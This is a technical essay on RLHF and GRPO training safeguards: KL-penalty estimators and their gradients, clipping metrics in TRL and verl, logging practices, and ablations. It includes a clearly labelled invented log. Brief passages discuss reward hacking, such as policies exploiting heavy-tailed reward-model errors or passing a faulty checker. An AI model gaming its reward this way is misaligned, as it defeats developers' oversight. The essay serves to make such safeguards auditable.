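A dashboard that plots the average log-ratio would show 0.193 whichever formula the loss contains. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the confusion to choosing a loss by how well it estimates the divergence's value, when the optimizer uses only the gradient. They also show that using the log-ratio in the reward is equivalent to using the squared form in the loss, so both entries in the table are 0.222.

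When the log-ratio is a term in the loss, the reference policy has no effect on the update. Its log-probability doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so its gradient is zero for every sample, not just on average. Replacing the reference with an untrained network would change the logged divergence a great deal but leave every update the same.

The variance-reduced form does pull the policy toward the reference on average, but Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the term added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by a number λ leaves the estimator's average correct, but makes the expected gradient λ times the gradient of the reversed divergence. In the example, the expected gradient is 0.15 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 0, and at λ = −1 it pushes the policy away from the reference.

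The reversed divergence can be a stronger restraint than the intended one. Suppose the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the intended penalty picks the second action about twice in a billion samples, while the best policy under the reversed penalty picks it 2.4% of the time. A developer who wants to preserve variety might prefer the reversed penalty, but it is a different safeguard from the one in the formula.

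The name "variance-reduced" can also mislead. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. For single samples, the plain log-ratio averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the variance-reduced form averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the lower average to numerical instability and the large spread to rare samples for which πref/π is enormous, such as negative reviews that the reference model would write often and the trained model almost never. In this experiment, the variance-reduced estimator would have made even the logged divergence unreliable.

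### When older samples change the answer

The expected gradient of the log-ratio is zero only when the samples come from the current policy. Suppose the policy generated a batch when its probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, and updates on that batch have since moved them to 0.8 and 0.2. The average derivative of the log-ratio over the batch is now 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10. A step against this gradient raises z, so the penalty moves the policy further from the reference. More generally, the penalty pushes the policy away from the older version that generated the batch, because minimizing the log-ratio makes the sampled text less likely.

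The squared form is also no longer exact. In the same example, its expected gradient becomes 0.286, while the true value is still 0.222. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this error is generally smaller than that of the other two forms.

The fix is to multiply each estimate by the importance ratio π/πold before differentiating. Amini and colleagues explain that this works because the old policy's samples don't depend on the current weights, so the weights affect the expected value only through the formula, which automatic differentiation can handle. It also works when the old and current policies are the same. The ratio then equals 1 but, as with the importance ratio in GRPO, its gradient is not zero, and that gradient supplies the missing part of the expected gradient. For the log-ratio in the example, the expected gradient becomes 0.222 in both cases.

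Zhang (2025) points out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight. Adding it corrects the term, but the weight for a whole answer is a product of one ratio per token, so it can vary wildly over a long text.

With one update per batch, every sample comes from the current policy, so a pipeline can combine an ineffective KL penalty with ratio clipping that cannot take effect. Its configuration would still list a clipping width and a KL coefficient.

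### Experiments with the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos tested the derivation on a policy with 100 possible actions, using four samples per gradient estimate and repeating each experiment 100 times. They started the policy away from the reference and trained it only to reduce the KL divergence. The differentiated squared form lowered the divergence as expected, and the variance-reduced form lowered it more slowly. With the differentiated log-ratio, the divergence rose, probably because updates that average to zero still move the weights at random.

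They then started the policy at the reference and added rewards. The optimal policy in this setting is known exactly and is proportional to πref · exp(reward/β). Training with the correct gradient approached this policy, and got closer with more samples. The variance-reduced form converged to the optimum for the reversed divergence instead, and extra samples did not eliminate its gap from the target policy.

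In language models, the size of the error depended on how far the policy moved. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the reference solution. The differentiated log-ratio gave the worst trade-off between reward and divergence at every coefficient, as expected without a working penalty. The variance-reduced form and the correct gradient performed about equally well. The two-action example suggests why. When the policy has moved only to 0.55 and 0.45, the true gradient is 0.0497 and the reversed one is 0.0500.

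In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the variance-reduced form made little progress. This experiment tested how well each gradient reduces a large divergence when no reward opposes the reduction. Tang and Munos leave open whether the same happens in a long reinforcement learning run, where the policy drifts far from its reference.

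They name TRL and Open Instruct, an open-source training project, as code that the problem might affect, along with the pseudocode in the GRPO papers and later work that copied it. GRPO uses the variance-reduced form in the loss, so its penalty does affect the expected gradient, but it moves the policy toward the optimum of the reversed divergence. The list doesn't show that any particular model was trained without a working penalty, since that depends on the estimator, where the penalty is placed and the version of the code.

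### Whole answers and single tokens

A KL loss can have the correct gradient for each token and still miss part of the gradient for the whole answer. The divergence between two language models over complete answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An early token affects this sum through its own divergence and through the context it creates for all later tokens. The full gradient therefore multiplies each token's score by the summed log-ratios of that token and every later one, while a loss that treats tokens separately uses only the token's own log-ratio.

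In a two-token example, the first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each under both policies. The policies also agree after A, but after B the trained policy uses the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 from the earlier example, while the reference uses 0.5 and 0.5. The expected divergence of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.193, or about 0.096. The policy could lower it by writing B less often, and the full gradient for the first token's logit is 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048. The token-level gradient for that logit is zero because the first token's distribution matches the reference. The token-level penalty therefore corrects the drift after B but does not discourage B itself.

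In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, the gradient for whole answers lowered total divergence faster than the best token-level version, and reducing its noise helped further. Total divergence was both the objective and the measure of success, so this confirms that the whole-answer gradient lowers the divergence it targets, but doesn't show that penalizing whole answers makes a better reasoning model.

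Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue against whole-answer KL penalties for reasoning. These count the divergence of all later tokens against each token, and a long chain of thought may have thousands of them. They report that this does not help when answers are long and rewards are reliable, and recommend token-level penalties. They agree that differentiating some KL estimators gives the wrong gradient, and construct estimators with both the right average value and the right token-level gradient by multiplying by a ratio that equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient. Their full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. It also replaced the fixed reference with a slowly moving average of the policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the estimator alone.

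### Placing the penalty in the reward or the loss

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the log-ratio and the variance-reduced form in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fully on-policy updates and KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

With the log-ratio in the loss, training became unstable at some coefficients for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Where training stayed stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did without a penalty, which is consistent with an expected gradient of zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the instability comes from noise. In the two-action example, each sample contributes either 0.2 or −0.8 times β, so a larger β adds noise while the expected gradient stays at zero.

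This case doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between active and inoperative safeguards. The term changes every update and may ruin the run, so removing it can change the result, but it provides none of the restraint the developers added it for. A controller that raises β whenever the divergence exceeds a target would amplify the noise. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reproduces such a controller from the first work to apply RLHF to language models. It raises or lowers β in proportion to the relative gap between measured and target divergence, with that gap capped at 20%.

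Using the variance-reduced form in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. The table above helps explain why, since the form's expected gradient in the reward is −0.078, which has the wrong sign. The estimator is never negative, so it penalizes actions that have become less likely than under the reference as well as those that have become more likely. The second action, whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, is penalized by 0.584, compared with 0.095 for the first, so training makes it even less likely.

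Two configurations were stable: the variance-reduced form in the loss, as in GRPO, and the log-ratio in the reward, whose gradient is correct for whole answers. The log-ratio in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with it were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher on the science questions.

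However, the same coefficient may restrain the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, since their gradients differ. Shah and colleagues also found that lower coefficients gave better scores in both, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. They measured the reversed divergence and the randomness of the policies' outputs, but neither explained the difference.

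Another experiment supports the algebra more directly. Using the variance-reduced form in both the reward and the loss adds the two parts of the gradient together, which gives −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222 in the example. Qwen no longer collapsed when trained this way, and it outperformed the version trained with the term only in the loss.

Shah and colleagues also trained asynchronously, on text generated by models up to 20 versions out of date. None of the four configurations gives an exact gradient in this setting, but the same two kept training stable in settings where it failed without a penalty. A KL term can help with stale data even when its gradient is not exact.

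Library settings determine whether the KL term goes in the reward or the loss, as well as which estimator is used. According to Shah and colleagues, verl puts the log-ratio in the reward if the user turns on its reward penalty and selects the estimator named "kl". OpenRLHF, another training library, does the same if the user selects "k1" and leaves the separate KL loss off. An auditor who reads only β cannot tell which gradient the pipeline uses.

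### Coefficients that are too small

A penalty with the right gradient can still be negligible next to the reward. In the two-action example, if the first action earns 1 and the second 0, the gradient of the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The penalty's gradient is 0.222 · β, so the two balance at β = 0.72. According to Lecture 10, Open Instruct currently uses a fixed β of 0.05. At that value, the penalty would cancel only 7% of the reward's gradient in this example, and at 0.001 it would cancel 0.14%. The best policy depends only on reward/β, so multiplying all rewards by 100 weakens a penalty as much as dividing its coefficient by 100.

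These figures do not carry over directly to a language model, whose answers have many tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average divergence of 0.02 per token has a total divergence of 20. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 1, equal to the full reward for a correct solution. If the code averages the divergence over tokens before subtracting the penalty from the reward, the penalty is 0.001 with the same coefficient.

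In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the rewards but not the KL term in the loss, so multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect. For a prompt the policy solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the KL coefficient β counts half as much relative to the original reward. For one it solves 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so β counts about a tenth as much. β therefore restrains the policy least, relative to the reward, on prompts it almost always fails or almost always solves.

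*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how scale matters for a related penalty, which keeps the policy close to the one that generated the data. For a token with advantage A and importance ratio r, a penalty of (r − 1)²/(2ε) makes the best ratio 1 + ε·A. With ε = 0.2, the best ratio is 1.2 when the advantage is 1, but 2 when it is 5. Multiplying the penalty by |A| keeps the best ratio at 1.2 for any positive advantage. Removing this factor lowered performance and destabilized training in two of the paper's set-ups. Yao and colleagues conclude that the gradient a penalty produces matters more than the divergence it nominally measures.

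The Countdown run that collapsed despite a coefficient of 0.001 shows that a nonzero KL penalty can be too weak. How strong the penalty is at that coefficient depends on the reward scale, the answer length and the averaging method.

### When a low divergence does not protect

A KL penalty may have the right gradient and a sensible coefficient, keep the divergence low, and still allow the failure it should prevent. Developers penalize divergence because reward models make errors, and they expect fewer serious errors on text similar to the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this reasoning fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

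Their construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference policy a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The trained policy raises the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02

Moving the threshold to a million and the probability to 0.00001 gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003. The divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises this way, so for any fixed β, a high enough threshold makes the penalty smaller than the gain. If the original probability of exceeding a threshold t instead fell as e⁻ᵗ, the first shift would produce a divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold further would not reduce it.

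Kwa and colleagues extend the result from reward distributions to language-model policies, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text. If true usefulness has a light tail, then in the limit a policy whose divergence approaches zero can be no more useful than the original model, however high its measured reward. Such a policy would pass a check of the gradient formula, and its low logged divergence would look reassuring.

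The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. The result of a run depends on the optimizer, and an answer with a one-in-a-trillion probability would almost never appear among the samples. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They used two models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used one of the two, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

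Bounded rewards, such as the 0-or-1 scores common in mathematics training, prevent this failure, but a policy can still learn to pass a faulty checker. Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that usefulness can grow without limit as β falls if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, but they expect real errors to violate independence. They suspect this is why optimizing a reward model too hard made answers worse in earlier experiments, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed.

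### Leaving the penalty out on purpose

Some developers would say it doesn't matter if a KL penalty has no expected effect, since many reasoning pipelines already omit the penalty. Shah and colleagues cite the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, who argue against any KL penalty because it limits exploration and uses memory. Shah and colleagues' own results partly support this view. Raising the coefficient lowered scores in the stable configurations, and when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the version without a penalty did best.

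This is a good argument for deleting the term, but not for keeping one that fails. Differentiating the log-ratio adds noise, and the pipeline still has to run the reference model for probabilities that never affect the updates. The case for deleting the term also depends on the reward. A program that checks a final answer has no learned preferences for the policy to exploit, but a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. If a pipeline built for checkable answers later adds a reward model for style or helpfulness, developers who left out the KL term know they must reconsider that decision, while developers who have a nonzero β and a plausible divergence in the log may assume the protection is already there.

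## What logged statistics show about whether a safeguard acts

A derivation can show whether a safeguard is able to act, and a log can show whether it did, if the logged number counts the safeguard's actions rather than a related event. Libraries often use similar names for different counts, so an auditor usually has to find the line of code that computes a number before drawing conclusions from it.

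### Two ways to count clipping

The usual statistic for ratio clipping is the clip fraction. A program can count the tokens whose importance ratio lies outside the clipping interval, or it can count the tokens for which clipping removes the gradient. Only the second count measures how often the safeguard acts, because clipping keeps a gradient that would move the ratio back toward the interval. Suppose the interval is 0.8 to 1.2 and a batch of 1,000 tokens has 30 ratios above it, 18 of them for tokens with a positive advantage, and 20 ratios below it, 9 of them for tokens with a negative advantage. Then 5% of the ratios are outside the interval, but clipping removes only 2.7% of the gradients.

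In *grpo_trainer.py*, TRL's GRPO trainer counts a token as clipped only when clipping removes its gradient. This happens when the token's ratio is above the upper limit and its advantage is positive, or when the ratio is below the lower limit and the advantage is negative. The Hugging Face documentation for the same metrics gives only the condition on the ratio, so a reader would expect a larger number. The standard PPO loss in verl also counts only tokens whose gradients are removed.

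Both libraries divide by the total number of answer tokens, including those with an advantage of zero, which clipping cannot affect. If 400 of the 1,000 tokens in the example came from prompts whose answers all earned the same reward, clipping would have removed 27 of the 600 nonzero gradients, or 4.5%. TRL logs the share of samples from such prompts as a separate metric. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), a documentation page for training image generators, treats a share that stays above about half as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks have the wrong difficulty.

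Dual clipping sets a second limit for tokens with a negative advantage and a very large ratio, and it needs its own count. verl logs this count under a name ending in "lower", although it counts ratios above 3.0. In TRL, the metric with "low" in its name refers to the lower end of the ordinary interval. TRL also offers a second limit, but its clip counter leaves out the tokens this limit affects because it counts large ratios only when the advantage is positive. TRL's "clipped_ratio" metric for completions is the share of answers cut off at the maximum length and is unrelated to importance ratios.

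The same key in verl's log can change its meaning when the user selects another loss:

| Loss | What the clip fraction counts | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Ratios past the limit in the rewarded direction | Clipping removes it |
| CISPO | Ratios outside the interval on either side | It remains, with a capped weight |
| Clip-Cov | Tokens that an additional covariance rule selects | The rule removes it; ordinary clipping also acts but goes uncounted |
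| SAPO | Nothing: the code always logs 0 | A smooth function shrinks it as the ratio moves away from 1 |

With SAPO's default setting, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 3 keeps only about 42% of its unclipped gradient, but the logged clip fraction is zero. Clip-Cov's extra rule selects at most about 0.02% of tokens by default, so the logged fraction stays below that in any large batch, no matter how many gradients ordinary clipping removes.

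A clip fraction of zero, even when computed correctly, can mean either that clipping is slack or that it is inoperative. The range of the ratios distinguishes the two. If the largest ratio in a batch is 1.05, the ratios move but stay inside the clipping interval, so clipping is slack. If every ratio is exactly 1 at every update, clipping is inoperative because it has nothing to act on. The training library twinkle-kit logs the largest ratio alongside its clip fractions, so this check needs no extra code.

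### Token-level and sequence-level clipping

Clip fractions from different algorithms are hardly comparable. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and with GSPO, which clips whole answers. GSPO's importance ratio is

s = (π(answer) / πold(answer))^(1/length)

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the ratios of all tokens in the answer. Averaging keeps it very close to 1, so GSPO uses narrow limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. For GRPO, Zheng and colleagues used limits of 0.2 below and 0.27 above.

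Suppose only one token's probability has changed in a 1,000-token answer with a positive advantage. If that token's ratio is 1.4, GRPO clips it, and the clip fraction is 0.1%. The geometric mean of the answer's token ratios is 1.00034, so GSPO clips nothing. If the token's ratio is 2, GRPO still clips only that token, but the geometric mean rises to 1.0007 and GSPO removes the gradient from the whole answer, so its clip fraction is 100%.

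Over the full runs, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the clipping limits did not change the order of magnitude of this difference. GSPO still reached better results with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and make poor use of the samples. The comparison doesn't show that more clipping improves training, because GSPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, and the GRPO run needed an additional technique to keep the model's internal routing stable. It does show that a high clip fraction isn't a reliable sign of a badly configured run. A low clip fraction doesn't prove that clipping is unimportant either, since limits that act on under 1% of updates can have a large effect on training.

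Libraries also count clipped answers differently. With sequence-level ratios, TRL logs the share of answers that are clipped, while verl logs the share of tokens that are in clipped answers. If GSPO clips one answer of 3,000 tokens but not three others of 1,000 tokens each, TRL logs 25% and verl logs 50%.

### Clipping tokens whose policy has not changed

A correct count of removed gradients can still give a false impression of how far the policy has moved. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a run in which rounding caused most of the clipping. In a deliberately trivial task, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reward was minus the length of its answer, so the best policy was to stop immediately. The generating program used BF16, a 16-bit number format with a relative precision of about 0.4%, while the training program used 32-bit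 numbers. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the average reward stayed between −101 and −96. When both programs used BF16, it rose from −109 to −20 within 100 steps.

To find the cause, Hugging Face ran an additional BF16 pass with the current weights at every step and used it to split the logarithm of each importance ratio into two parts:

log r = (log π₁₆ − log πold) + (log π₃₂ − log π₁₆)

π₁₆ and π₃₂ are the current policy's probabilities at the two precisions, and πold is the probability that the generating program stored. The first part measures how much the policy has changed since it wrote the answer, and the second is the precision gap. If the policy has not changed for a token, a gap of 0.25 produces a ratio of 1.28, above the limit of 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the token then loses its gradient before the policy has learned anything from it. The case study calls this phantom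 clipping.

The average gap was only 0.076 in absolute value, but some tokens had gaps of up to 3. At step 3, when the policy had barely moved, clipping removed 13.5% of the gradients in the mismatched run and 1.0% in the matched one. At step 5, 17.2% of tokens in the mismatched run were outside the limits only because of the precision gap, and 0.4% because of real changes in the policy. By step 30, those shares had risen to 23.7% and 9.5%.

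Hugging Face then raised ε to 10, so that practically no token could reach the clipping limit, and left the precision gap in the ratio. This run converged, so clipping had been binding in the original run, but it had prevented learning instead of limiting drift. The mismatched run also converged with the usual ε and a tenfold higher learning rate, so a mismatch doesn't always ruin training. Hugging Face warns that removing the limit may destabilize training on harder tasks.

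The clip fraction at the first update on each batch is a simple way to detect clipping caused by numerical differences. If the pipeline generates each batch with the current weights, every ratio should be 1 at that point, so any clipping must come from those differences. In an asynchronous pipeline, stale weights also change the ratios, and separating the two causes takes an extra pass like Hugging Face's.

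A pipeline can make the first-update count zero by recomputing πold with the training program, but the mismatch remains and is simply no longer counted. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Training was stable with a limit based on the generating program's probabilities, but when they based the same limit on recomputed probabilities, the difference between the two programs grew and performance collapsed. One of Hugging Face's successful fixes avoids this problem by keeping the generating program's probability in the denominator and computing the numerator in BF16.

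### Large ratios and small changes in probability

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 and clipping can act, although the probability has changed by only 0.001. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 is 90 times as large, but its ratio is 1.18, so clipping does not act. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19 with a ratio of about 0.81, which is still inside the usual interval.

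Qi and colleagues relate the ratio r to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible tokens. Total variation also equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. Clipping therefore tests a single-sample estimate of this average.

In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. Removing both limits for tokens below 0.1 made training more efficient, which suggests that much of the clipping had restrained harmless changes. But removing only the lower limit for these tokens led to fast early progress followed by a decline, so the limits gave some protection. The precision gap makes the bias toward clipping rare tokens worse. In Hugging Face's run, the gap was about 50 times larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

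A log is more informative if it includes the average and largest values of |π − πold| for the sampled tokens alongside the clip fraction. The program already has both probabilities, so this adds almost no computation. If the clip fraction is 3% but the clipped tokens' probabilities have changed by an average of only 0.001, clipping is acting mostly on small changes. If the clip fraction is zero but some tokens' probabilities have changed by 0.15, the policy may be changing considerably without reaching the clipping limits.

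### Bursts that averages hide

If clipping acts on half of the tokens in each of 20 updates and in no others, the average clipping rate over a run of 10,000 updates is 0.1%, even though the run may have depended on clipping in those 20 updates.

Logged values are often already averages. TRL computes a clip fraction on each device, records the mean and the maximum over devices, and then averages all the records since the last log entry, including the maxima. If a run uses eight devices, makes one record per step and logs every ten steps, and one device clips 40% of its tokens in one step with no other clipping, the log shows a mean of 0.5% and a "maximum" of 4%, although the true maximum was 40%. Logging every step reduces this averaging, but gradient accumulation can still put several records into one step.

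The clip fraction also depends on an update's position within a batch: it is normally near zero for the first of several updates, and the policy has more room to drift with each later one. Logging the updates separately shows how much of the clipping happens in the last one, where a limit is most likely to matter. For the whole run, recording the largest clip fraction in any single update and the number of updates above some level, such as 5%, would reveal most bursts of clipping without storing every token's ratio.

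### Gradient norms before clipping

For gradient-norm clipping, the program should log the length of the gradient before clipping, the threshold, and the share of optimizer steps on which that length exceeds the threshold. Kempner Institute's *Gradient utilities*, a documentation page for a language-model training library, describes a clipping function that returns the length before clipping for logging. Logging the length after clipping instead would hide how large the spikes were, because that length never exceeds the threshold.

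The share of clipped steps has to be computed from individual steps, because averaging can hide clipping. If nine gradients have length 0.5 and one has length 5, the average is 0.95, which is below a threshold of c = 1 even though clipping shortened one gradient in ten. The share also doesn't show whether clipping shortened a gradient by 1% or by 90%, so the log should include the factor min(1, c/‖g‖) for each step. With Adam, this factor still doesn't measure the effect on the weights, because Adam rescales the gradient before updating them.

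The logged gradient length can be wrong. Large models spread their weights over many devices, and may lay out some weights differently from others. According to the Kempner Institute, PyTorch's standard clipping function cannot correctly combine gradients from different layouts, so the institute's library adds up the squared lengths for each layout and then takes the square root. The function uses the same length for logging and clipping. If the clipping threshold is 1 and the function computes 0.8 for a gradient whose true length is 2, clipping appears unnecessary in the log and the gradient passes unchanged.

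The clipping call must also come after the program has accumulated the gradients from all parts of a batch and before the optimizer step. Measuring the gradient's length again as the optimizer receives it can confirm this. If the length is 4 before clipping and the threshold is 1, the second measurement should be 1.

### The penalty's share of the gradient

A KL penalty needs different statistics because the divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, not how strong the penalty is. TRL logs the divergence without multiplying it by β, and only if β is above zero. An older version of verl's documentation lists a default coefficient of 0.001 for the penalty in the reward, although the penalty is off by default. The metric that verl logs as "ppo_kl" measures how far the current policy is from the one that generated the batch, not from the reference policy.

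The same correct divergence can also come with different gradients. In verl, adding a plus sign to an estimator's name keeps its logged value but replaces its gradient with the squared form's gradient, which has the right expected value on fresh samples. For the same policy and text, "k3" and "k3+" therefore produce identical divergences but change the weights in different directions.

The code also caps the variance-reduced estimate at 10 per token. The estimate reaches this cap when a sampled token is about 13.6 times as likely under the reference policy as under the current one. Above that ratio the estimate is constant, so the penalty has no gradient for that token. The current policy rarely samples such tokens, but they are the ones whose probability has fallen furthest. The plus sign also avoids this problem, because the squared form has no cap.

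The direct measurement is to compute two gradients from the same batch, g_R from the reward part of the loss and g_KL from the divergence, and log

share = β · ‖g_KL‖ / ‖g_R‖

together with the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near −1 means that the penalty mainly opposes the reward, while one near 0 means that it pushes in an unrelated direction. If the penalty is part of the reward, the program can compute the gradient with the penalty and without it, and subtract. Each measurement takes an additional backward pass, so it is more practical every few hundred steps than at every step.

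These passes must use the loss exactly as the trainer computes it. In the precision study, Hugging Face first compared a distorted gradient with a clean one, leaving out the clip indicator, and found a cosine similarity above 0.95. When they compared the actual training gradient, which included clipping, with a clean one, the similarity was about 0.55. The first comparison had omitted clipping, which was stopping the model from learning.

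A large share can also be noise. In the earlier two-action example, differentiating the log-ratio gives an expected gradient of zero, but the average over 100 samples has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the logged length is usually above zero. Computing the penalty's gradient on two independent halves of a batch helps distinguish a systematic effect from noise, because the expected inner product of the two gradients equals the squared length of the expected gradient. If this product averages close to zero over many batches, the penalty has no consistent direction, even if the individual gradients are long.

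### Filters

A filter's basic statistic is its hit rate, the number of items removed divided by the number seen. Without the number seen, zero removals could mean that a million documents were clean or that the filter never ran. How much zero removals tell us also depends on how common violations are. A filter that compares training prompts with test questions should also log how many test questions it loaded, because if the file path is wrong and the list is empty, the filter will examine every prompt and remove none.

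Another check is to count the items that reach the next stage. If a filter sees 1,000,000 documents and removes 12,000, the trainer should load 988,000. If it loads 1,000,000, the filter works but the pipeline trains on the unfiltered copy. A high hit rate can also mislead, since a filter that matches a common phrase may remove thousands of harmless documents and still miss the ones it should catch.

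Some filters inside the training step act without being logged. TRL has an optional rule that drops an answer if its advantage is negative and the policy has drifted too far from the one that generated it. The loss function multiplies that answer's reward term by zero but does not log how often this happens. The clip counter does not account for the rule, so it can count tokens as clipped in answers that the rule has already dropped. An auditor could conclude from the log that clipping removed gradients that the rule had already set to zero.

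### An invented log

The following invented log covers 1,000 updates of a GRPO run. Each batch of 256 answers is used for four updates, so the log covers 64,000 answers. The clipping interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, the gradient threshold is 1 and β is 0.001. A filter is supposed to remove the reasoning from each answer before a reward model scores it.

| Safeguard | Invented log entries |
|---|---|
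| Ratio clipping | Gradients removed at the first to fourth update on each batch: 0%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.3% of tokens |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Update 12: length 3.20 before clipping and 1.00 at the optimizer. All other updates: at most 0.74 before clipping |
| Reasoning filter | 64,000 answers seen, 0 passages removed. Average length on arrival: 900 tokens |
| KL penalty | Average divergence per token rises from 0 to 0.08 |

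**Ratio clipping is active.** The counter measures removed gradients, and the zero at the first update suggests that later clipping comes from changes in the policy rather than a precision gap. The log doesn't show whether clipping binds. Repeating the run with ε = 10 and several random seeds would test that.

Gradient-norm clipping takes effect only on update 12. The measurement at the optimizer shows that the clipping call is correctly placed before the optimizer step. Without update 12, the log could not have ruled out a call placed after the step. To find out whether clipping that one update mattered, the developers could restart from an earlier checkpoint with clipping switched off.

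**The reasoning filter may not be working.** Answers of 900 tokens probably contain some reasoning, yet the filter has found none in 64,000 of them. It may be searching for a marker that this model doesn't write, or the model may explain its solutions at length without a separate reasoning passage. The developers can find out by running an answer with a known reasoning passage through the filter and inspecting the text that the reward model receives.

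A rising KL divergence doesn't settle whether the KL penalty works, because the divergence can rise both when the penalty is working but weak and when its expected gradient is zero. The next test is to compute the penalty's gradient on separate halves of several batches late in the run. If the gradients from the two halves show no consistent direction, the developers should check the estimator and where the code applies it. If they agree but the penalty's gradient is only 0.1% as large as the reward's, the penalty works but is weak, and a comparison run with β = 0 would show whether it changes the trained model.

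## Experiments that remove or switch off a safeguard

The most direct test of whether a safeguard binds is an ablation, in which developers remove it and keep everything else the same. If the results differ by more than two ordinary runs differ from each other, the safeguard was binding. If the results stay the same across several random seeds and a long enough run, it was not binding in that configuration, but it may have been either slack or inoperative.

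Pipelines that can repeat a run exactly allow a stricter test, which needs only one run with the safeguard and one without. If the safeguard never acted, every weight will be identical to the last digit, provided both runs draw the same random numbers. Few large pipelines are that repeatable, because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order and the resulting rounding differences grow over thousands of updates. Without exact repeatability, developers need to run several seeds to learn how much runs with the same settings normally differ.

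Most studies compare the reward or test scores with and without the safeguard. But removing a safeguard can leave these unchanged and still alter the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible continuations.

### Removing clipping and removing the correction

The importance ratio has two roles in GRPO's gradient. It determines which tokens clipping removes, and it multiplies the remaining gradients to correct for stale data. Zhang and colleagues removed one role at a time, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown for 300 steps with two updates per batch. In one variant they set the correction factor to 1 and kept clipping, and in the other they kept the factor and clipped no tokens.

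Training stayed stable without the correction, and the reward curve was only marginally worse. Removing clipping made training unstable, so clipping was binding in this set-up. Dropping the correction did not destabilize DAPO or GSPO either.

Switching off clipping alone lets a rewarded token whose probability has tripled enter the gradient with three times its normal weight. The instability might therefore come from a few large weights and not from the policy's drift. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training was still unstable when Zhang and colleagues removed the weighting as well as the clipping.

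One algorithm, Dr. GRPO, did not need clipping. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 in the standard form, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates. If one of eight answers is correct, that answer's advantage is 2.65 in GRPO but 0.875 in Dr. GRPO.

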